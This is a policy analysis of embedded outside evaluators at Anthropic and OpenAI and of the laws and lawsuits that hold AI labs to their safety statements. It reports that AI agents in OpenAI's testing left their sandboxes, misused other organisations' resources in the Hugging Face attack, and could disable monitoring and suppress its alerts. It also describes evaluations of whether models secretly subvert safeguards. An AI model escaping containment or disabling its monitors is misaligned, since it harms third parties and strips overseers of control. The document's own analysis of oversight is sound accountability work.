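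METR's independence at Anthropic is harder to judge. Anthropic chose METR and decides which evaluators belong in which tier, and NDTV reports that experts are concerned about labs picking their own reviewers. The report mentions the hardware and office space that Anthropic provides, but not whether it pays for METR's time. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to offend a company whose permission it needs to stay. But METR has already disagreed publicly with Anthropic over the threshold for automating research, though redactions hid some of its forecasts from readers.

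Some outsiders doubted that six people were enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that METR's staff would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the paperwork. His firm sells security services, but a rough calculation supports his argument. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs when it searched its records in July. At 50 runs per person per day, six people would need 470 working days to read them all. The evaluators will have to read a sample or use AI to do most of the reading.

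Others were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other frontier labs would follow.

### What OpenAI delivered

On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's post, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. The fourth, METR, now works with both companies. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each project and Apollo's account of its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest account of any of the four agreements.

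| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | How long | Interviews with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Only staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, after redactions; a special rule for what staff say |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Unclear | Will share some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
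| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitoring | Unclear | Unclear | After redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | Only staff whom OpenAI approves | One report, after redactions; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI looking for evidence on four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect a model reasoning about it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed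 not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarm about a model. Apollo can report this if it finds the alarm and the lack of response in the records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions, so readers would not learn that anyone had ignored an alarm. Apollo is the only one of the four known to have accepted this exact rule, but OpenAI has described a similar process for assessors in general.

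Transluce does not accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to the committee. This is valuable because the committee can learn about a problem even if OpenAI has removed it from the public version.

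The ban on discussing internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the summer's incidents showed that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model but not in released ones, the public will hear only the reassuring result about the released models.

Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work may be more useful for fixing OpenAI's models than for informing the public about them.

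METR will have deep access to a small part of OpenAI. It will set its own priorities within a single training run, and can test intermediate versions of the model and read the records of its monitors. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal for such assessments. METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

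### "Employee-like access"

None of OpenAI's four agreements seems to match what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce had no obvious reason to understate its access, and some reason not to annoy a company it hopes to work with again in 2027.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx compared this to being an employee who could discuss work only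 with approved colleagues. She thinks evaluators need to interview staff because staff can tell them what they have missed.

An approved list is particularly unlikely to reveal things the company doesn't know or doesn't want known. Documents usually record what a team decided, while a colleague might explain that the team was in a hurry and skipped a step. An employee who is worried about something like this is less likely to raise it if OpenAI will be told first. Anthropic has invited its staff to treat METR's people like colleagues, which is a large improvement, although it doesn't guarantee the private interviews METR had asked for.

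Limits on publication matter as much as limits on access. In the earlier calculation, credit is worth 5. If the penalty *F* is 10 and an evaluator has a 60 percent chance of discovering the truth and can publish whatever it finds, lying leaves the lab worse off by 1 on average (5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1). If the rules keep half of such discoveries from the public, the chance of exposure falls to 30 percent, and lying leaves the lab better off by 2 on average. OpenAI's terms are probably less damaging than that, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions. A suspicious gap is also bad publicity, though it is a milder penalty than a published finding.

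OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote on X that OpenAI was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

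The reply is partly persuasive. Nobody in the industry had run a programme like this for long, and a company that starts with short pilots can correct mistakes before it gives dozens of outsiders access to its secrets. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though the details are not settled. OpenAI also plans to give outsiders much more time than it did in the summer. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack first had two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six. That is at most 18 working days between them, while Apollo's six people could put in about 500 in four months if they all work full time. The summer's investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than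 a human researcher's.

OpenAI's point about standards is weaker. The industry has not agreed on any, but several had been written. METR published its proposals in October, and Anthropic's terms had been public for a month. Transluce plans to document its conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Altman also didn't need an industry standard to know roughly what an OpenAI employee can see. He could have promised a series of pilots with growing access, which would have left critics little to complain about.

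Anthropic does much better on the same test but doesn't fully pass. Mowshowitz wrote in December that neither company's commitment had fully held up in practice, because even a lab with nothing else to hide has intellectual property to protect. Ordinary employees at Anthropic may not see everything about model design either, so the limits on METR's access could be compatible with "employee-like" access. But the term could then describe the access that comes with very different jobs, and a lab could meet the standard by giving evaluators only as much access as its least trusted employees have.

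METR's presence in both companies may make the problem worse. Each lab has to trust that nothing METR sees will help its closest rival, even by accident. Separate teams and strict confidentiality would help, as they do at accounting firms that audit competitors. But a lab can avoid the risk entirely by not showing METR its best ideas.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI had also recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards they were worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

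When OpenAI announced its programme, Korbak wrote on X that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got real employee-level access, instead of being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's September post an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

In its public response, as reported by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI says that the November agreements are a beginning and that access will deepen, but it does not address the dismissals. The report does not give the company's reasons for dismissing the three or establish that they lost their jobs for supporting evaluators. The order of events suggests a link but does not prove one, since a company can dismiss people who work on safety for reasons unrelated to safety.

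Anyone can compare Korbak's description of the programme's terms with those that Transluce and Apollo published, and it matches them well. His criticism of the programme therefore doesn't depend on why he left or whether he is bitter. For his claim that OpenAI wants to retreat, he offers only an insider's judgement of its intentions.

The dismissals may still affect the evaluations. Staff who believe, rightly or not, that their colleagues lost their jobs over safety will be more careful about what they tell an assessor OpenAI has approved. OpenAI could reduce this effect by letting assessors interview anyone privately and promising not to ask who said what.

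### Whether the accord replaced the pledge

OpenAI wrote in its November post that the assessments "also support our commitments under the White House Accord", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited the accord but did not mention Altman's pledge, and he takes this as a sign that the company was backing away from that stronger promise. He hopes he is wrong and that OpenAI will use the pilot as a step toward fuller access.

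The November agreements are probably enough for the accord's third layer, and they go further than the accord in allowing the evaluators to publish. They fall short of Altman's post on access, and the two agreements with a stated length last six weeks and four months. The programme therefore looks better when it is compared with the accord, and a company that can choose which of its promises to mention will prefer the one it has kept. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, when it restated its promise of computing power in looser terms.

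The omission may have an innocent explanation. Altman made his pledge in a post on X, while OpenAI's leaders had signed the accord with the president, so the company may have thought the accord more fitting to cite in a formal announcement. California had also just sued OpenAI over its safety practices, which gave the company a reason to stress its cooperation with government. Even Amodei, who has an interest in keeping his own idea distinct, described the two loosely when he wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". OpenAI's reference to the accord therefore need not have been a manoeuvre.

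OpenAI has not withdrawn its September pledge, and signing the weaker accord did not release it from that pledge. But the accord gave OpenAI another standard to be judged by, and its reply to NPR did not say that employee-like access was still the goal. OpenAI could remove the doubt by saying that it is and giving a date. Until it does, the fairest description is that OpenAI immediately made the same promise as Anthropic but has adopted only part of Anthropic's practice.

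This is roughly what the earlier account of incentives would predict. Announcing evaluators takes little effort, so OpenAI could match Anthropic's announcement in an afternoon. Giving evaluators free access to the company is harder because it exposes trade secrets and takes up busy researchers' time, and OpenAI was slower to do it and stopped sooner.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The leaders of three other frontier labs responded warmly in September but didn't promise anything comparable. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction of Amodei's essay was correct but the details "need working through". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology.

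Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December. Google and Meta had at least taken part in METR's pilot in the spring, when they gave METR access to their best internal models. xAI did not take part. All three companies signed the accord, but they did so at a White House event with the president, so their signatures are weak evidence that they were following Anthropic.

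The other three labs also avoided much of the criticism that OpenAI received, because they had published no terms for reporters to scrutinize. A fair comparison would rank OpenAI behind Anthropic but ahead of those three.

The accord's deadlines, added on 3 December, should make the comparison easier. Each company should have its internal team and external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards and the board's review should follow by 31 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the first deadline mainly tests the other companies. But outsiders may not learn the result, because none of the four layers requires a company to name its auditor or publish the auditor's findings.

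The minimum standards could matter more. If they specify what an auditor may see, whom it may interview and what it may publish, OpenAI will no longer be able to argue that no standard exists, and Google, Meta and xAI will have specific requirements to meet. But the accord leaves the six signatories, who are competitors, to work out the standards among themselves, and they may settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. Those standards could require even less than a six-week pilot with approved interviews.

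## Laws that make published safety statements enforceable

Neither the White House Accord nor the September pledges on embedded evaluators set any penalty for breach. But three kinds of law can hold a lab accountable for what it publishes. California requires large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. General laws against deceiving consumers or investors apply even to statements that a lab had no duty to make, and officials have taken most of their action so far under these laws.

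### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Under the law, each lab writes most of the safety standards it must follow, and the state can fine the lab for departing from them.

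The act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spends billions of dollars on a model but has very little revenue therefore has no duty to publish a framework.

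A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed type. The listed types include a weapon made with the model's help and a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

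The developer must follow its framework but may change it. It must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days after a material change. A lab that cannot meet one of its own requirements could apparently weaken that requirement and release the model before explaining the change.

Developers must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. This rule would have made it harder for Google to defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services unpublished summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

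SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers are also forbidden to make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban can apply to an interview or a post on X as well as to the documents the act requires.

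Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the seriousness of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, even if it never lied about doing so. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected fine for a violation is at most $100,000, probably far less than a frontier lab would lose by delaying a major model for a week. The deterrent is stronger if a court finds many violations, or if customers and investors react to the finding.

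### Audits and laws elsewhere

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but lets them use assessors very little. Compulsory audits like those Illinois plans would raise *p*, the chance that outsiders detect a false claim, and a lab could not end them when the findings became awkward. But if auditors check only whether a lab followed its own framework, a lab whose framework requires very little will get a good report. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests this is a real danger.

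In September 2026 OpenAI said it supported California bills to create a system of independent safety assessments and set standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. This support is compatible with its reluctance two months later to give evaluators broad access, because a lab that finds audits burdensome may still prefer a law that requires them of every lab over a promise that only it and Anthropic have made.

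New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. The European Union's AI Act differs more because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" regardless of what they have promised.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
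| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Document every model; for the most capable, also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

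For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the California maximum for one violation.

The EU also gives some legal weight to its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the European Commission, which can consider their adherence to the code when it judges whether they have complied with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

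### Laws against deception

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement.

A specific claim is much riskier for a lab than a vague one. If a lab writes that it runs every dangerous test on machines with no route to the internet, a single dangerous test on a machine with such a route makes the claim false. If it writes that it takes safety extremely seriously, a court will probably dismiss this as puffery, the legal term for boasts that no reasonable person would rely on.

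A statement about the present is also easier to challenge in court than a promise about the future. A lab that makes a sincere promise and later breaks it has not lied. To show that OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power was fraudulent, a prosecutor would need evidence of what OpenAI intended or could expect at the time. If OpenAI later claimed to have delivered the computing power, a prosecutor could more easily check that claim against the company's records.

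Under securities law, a company that sells shares to the public can also be liable for leaving important facts out of its prospectus if the omission makes the document misleading. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued before Anthropic's share sale that the company's warnings about AI had carried no consequences for it until then, but now would. Critics could quote the filing against Anthropic if it described the danger in the terms its own staff use, but if it played the danger down, it risked misleading investors.

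OpenAI has also made at least one strictly binding commitment. To get approval for its corporate restructuring in 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that included security commitments. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta can enforce the agreement without showing that any of OpenAI's public statements misled people.

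### Enforcement before the California suit

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" hacking ability, and the watchdog read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model acting against OpenAI's wishes. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods.

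The duty to follow a framework is very weak if labs can resolve every ambiguity in their own favour after a release. A court might reject OpenAI's reading, but the Midas Project could not seek a penalty under SB 53, and Bonta does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

State officials have relied more on consumer law. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging among other things that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. By November, at least seven other states had sued over similar alleged harms to users. These suits concern what ChatGPT tells the public rather than OpenAI's conduct in its own laboratories, which is the subject of the investigations that followed the Hugging Face breach.

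On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. They demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the attack until it could run them safely. Alabama joined the letter and then issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that Alabama wanted to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws.

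The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. An inquiry may end without any accusation. If it ends in a settlement, the company usually accepts an order, and the FTC can seek fines if the company later breaks it. A lab could then be fined for breaking a promise it first made voluntarily.

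In November, four private nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now develop Musk's models. Their suit, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order, not damages. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

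### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community, but not SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on violations of other statutes, but it can also target misleading statements without relying on SB 53.

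Bonta relies on what OpenAI told the public about its internal testing. He alleges that OpenAI claimed to monitor its models robustly, to test them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage, and to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

Bonta contrasts these assurances with OpenAI's alleged conduct. He says that OpenAI deliberately removes the safeguards it gives its public models during some training and testing. In the weeks before the attack, he says, it missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

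If a court accepts this account, it will still have to decide how a reasonable reader would have understood OpenAI's statements. Most people know that no computer system is perfectly secure, so OpenAI could argue that "isolated" never meant escape-proof. That defence would be weaker for a claim of constant oversight if agents misbehaved for weeks and nobody responded. The exact wording matters, since "we monitor our models" is easier to defend than "we monitor every action our models take".

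Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

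California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes as monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The total penalty will depend mainly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted each of a million people who had seen a misleading statement, the penalty would be $5 billion (1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500). These figures are illustrations, but the difference between them helps explain why a law with a small fine per violation can worry a large company.

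A court order to change its practices may matter more to OpenAI than a fine. SB 53 provides civil penalties but no specific power to order a lab to rebuild its test environments. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its models as it has said it does, which would turn its announcement into a binding commitment.

OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which conflicts with Bonta's account of the subpoenas. OpenAI's objection is a fair point about whom to sue, but a misleading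 statement wouldn't become true because other labs have the same problem. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

Enforcement of this kind depends heavily on one elected official, California Attorney General Rob Bonta. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, so California has a large financial stake in the companies it polices. The state also needs staff who can understand those companies. A year before the suit, Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

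### Whether liability makes labs promise less

A lab can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises, but also by making fewer of them or wording them vaguely. Even a lab that sincerely intends to keep its promises has this incentive. Suppose a specific promise earns the lab 5 units of credit, but there is a one in ten chance that events will force the lab to break it. A vague statement earns 2 units and carries no legal risk. The lab then does better on average with the vague statement if the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 30 units.

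| Penalty for breaking the promise | Average gain from the specific promise | What the lab prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | The specific promise |
| 20 | 5 − 2 = 3 | The specific promise |
| 60 | 5 − 6 = −1 | The vague statement |

A heavier penalty deters bluffing, as the earlier calculation showed, but it also discourages sincere labs from being specific. A law that punishes only dishonest statements avoids much of this problem, because a lab that made a promise sincerely and then failed to keep it would not be penalized. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the exemption doesn't cover a lab's failure to follow its own framework.

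In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed an activist to sue Nike under the state's consumer laws over its public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court rejected Nike's argument that its statements were political debate protected by the constitution's guarantee of free speech. Nike cited the case when it withheld its next corporate responsibility report, so the risk of liability did stop the company from reporting for a time. It settled in 2003 and resumed reporting in 2005.

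When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy and might go beyond what the law required. However, an Anthropic web page about its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, lists both documents under one heading. A reader could easily miss that the state can fine Anthropic for violating the framework but not solely for violating the policy.

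The separation between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework fits Calvin's objection quite well. His complaint that the compliance framework is weaker suggests that Anthropic promised less where it could be fined. But Anthropic did not withdraw the voluntary policy, so the public lost nothing it had before SB 53 and gained a second document that the state can enforce. Separating the documents also doesn't exempt the voluntary policy from the law. Anthropic could break its promise of outside review without violating SB 53, provided that the compliance framework contains no such promise. But it could not safely claim that the review had taken place when it hadn't, because that would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

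The changes in the voluntary frameworks are weaker evidence for the objection. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published their clauses about less careful rivals, and Anthropic had loosened several of its rules, before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave reasons other than the law, and the law applied to its separate compliance framework.

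The timing doesn't rule out an effect, because labs could see such laws coming. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and lawyers may have started to write more cautiously then. It would be easier to attribute a change to legal risk if a lab deleted a specific safeguard from its SB 53 framework but kept it in a voluntary document. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing successive versions of each lab's SB 53 framework, since labs must publish a justification for every material change.

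Liability may also make labs less candid about danger. In their suit, the nonprofits quote warnings from the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and accept that the companies "are not wrong". Their main accusation is not that the companies hid risks. Bonta also bases part of his case on failures that OpenAI disclosed. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a lab should investigate and publish less.

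Securities law can make companies liable for omitting risks from a prospectus, which seems to lead them to publish more warnings. According to the nonprofits, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Few companies would volunteer that in an advertisement. Liability for broken promises, by contrast, leads companies to make fewer promises, so a law that aims for both candour and specific commitments has to require both.

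SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover, so a large developer can't reduce its legal exposure by leaving out internal use or the theft of model weights. But the act mostly requires a lab to describe its approach to each subject, without specifying how demanding that approach must be. A lab could write that it will consider appropriate safeguards in light of all relevant factors, which it would have little trouble doing.

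The same problem arises when a lab promises only to assess its own safety carefully. Mowshowitz objected that under Anthropic's 2026 policy the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Making that promise enforceable would change very little. If a rule is precise but the lab decides when it applies, a fine for breaking the framework would add to the pressure Karnofsky described to find that models are below the thresholds.

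Legislators could require each lab's safety framework to specify the test for each threshold, the result that triggers a safeguard, the safeguard, and the person who decides. The lab could still choose the details and revise them as the science improves, but it would have to publish any weaker rule before relying on it. Someone outside the lab would also need access to the test results, because a precise threshold is of little use if only the lab can tell when a model has crossed it.
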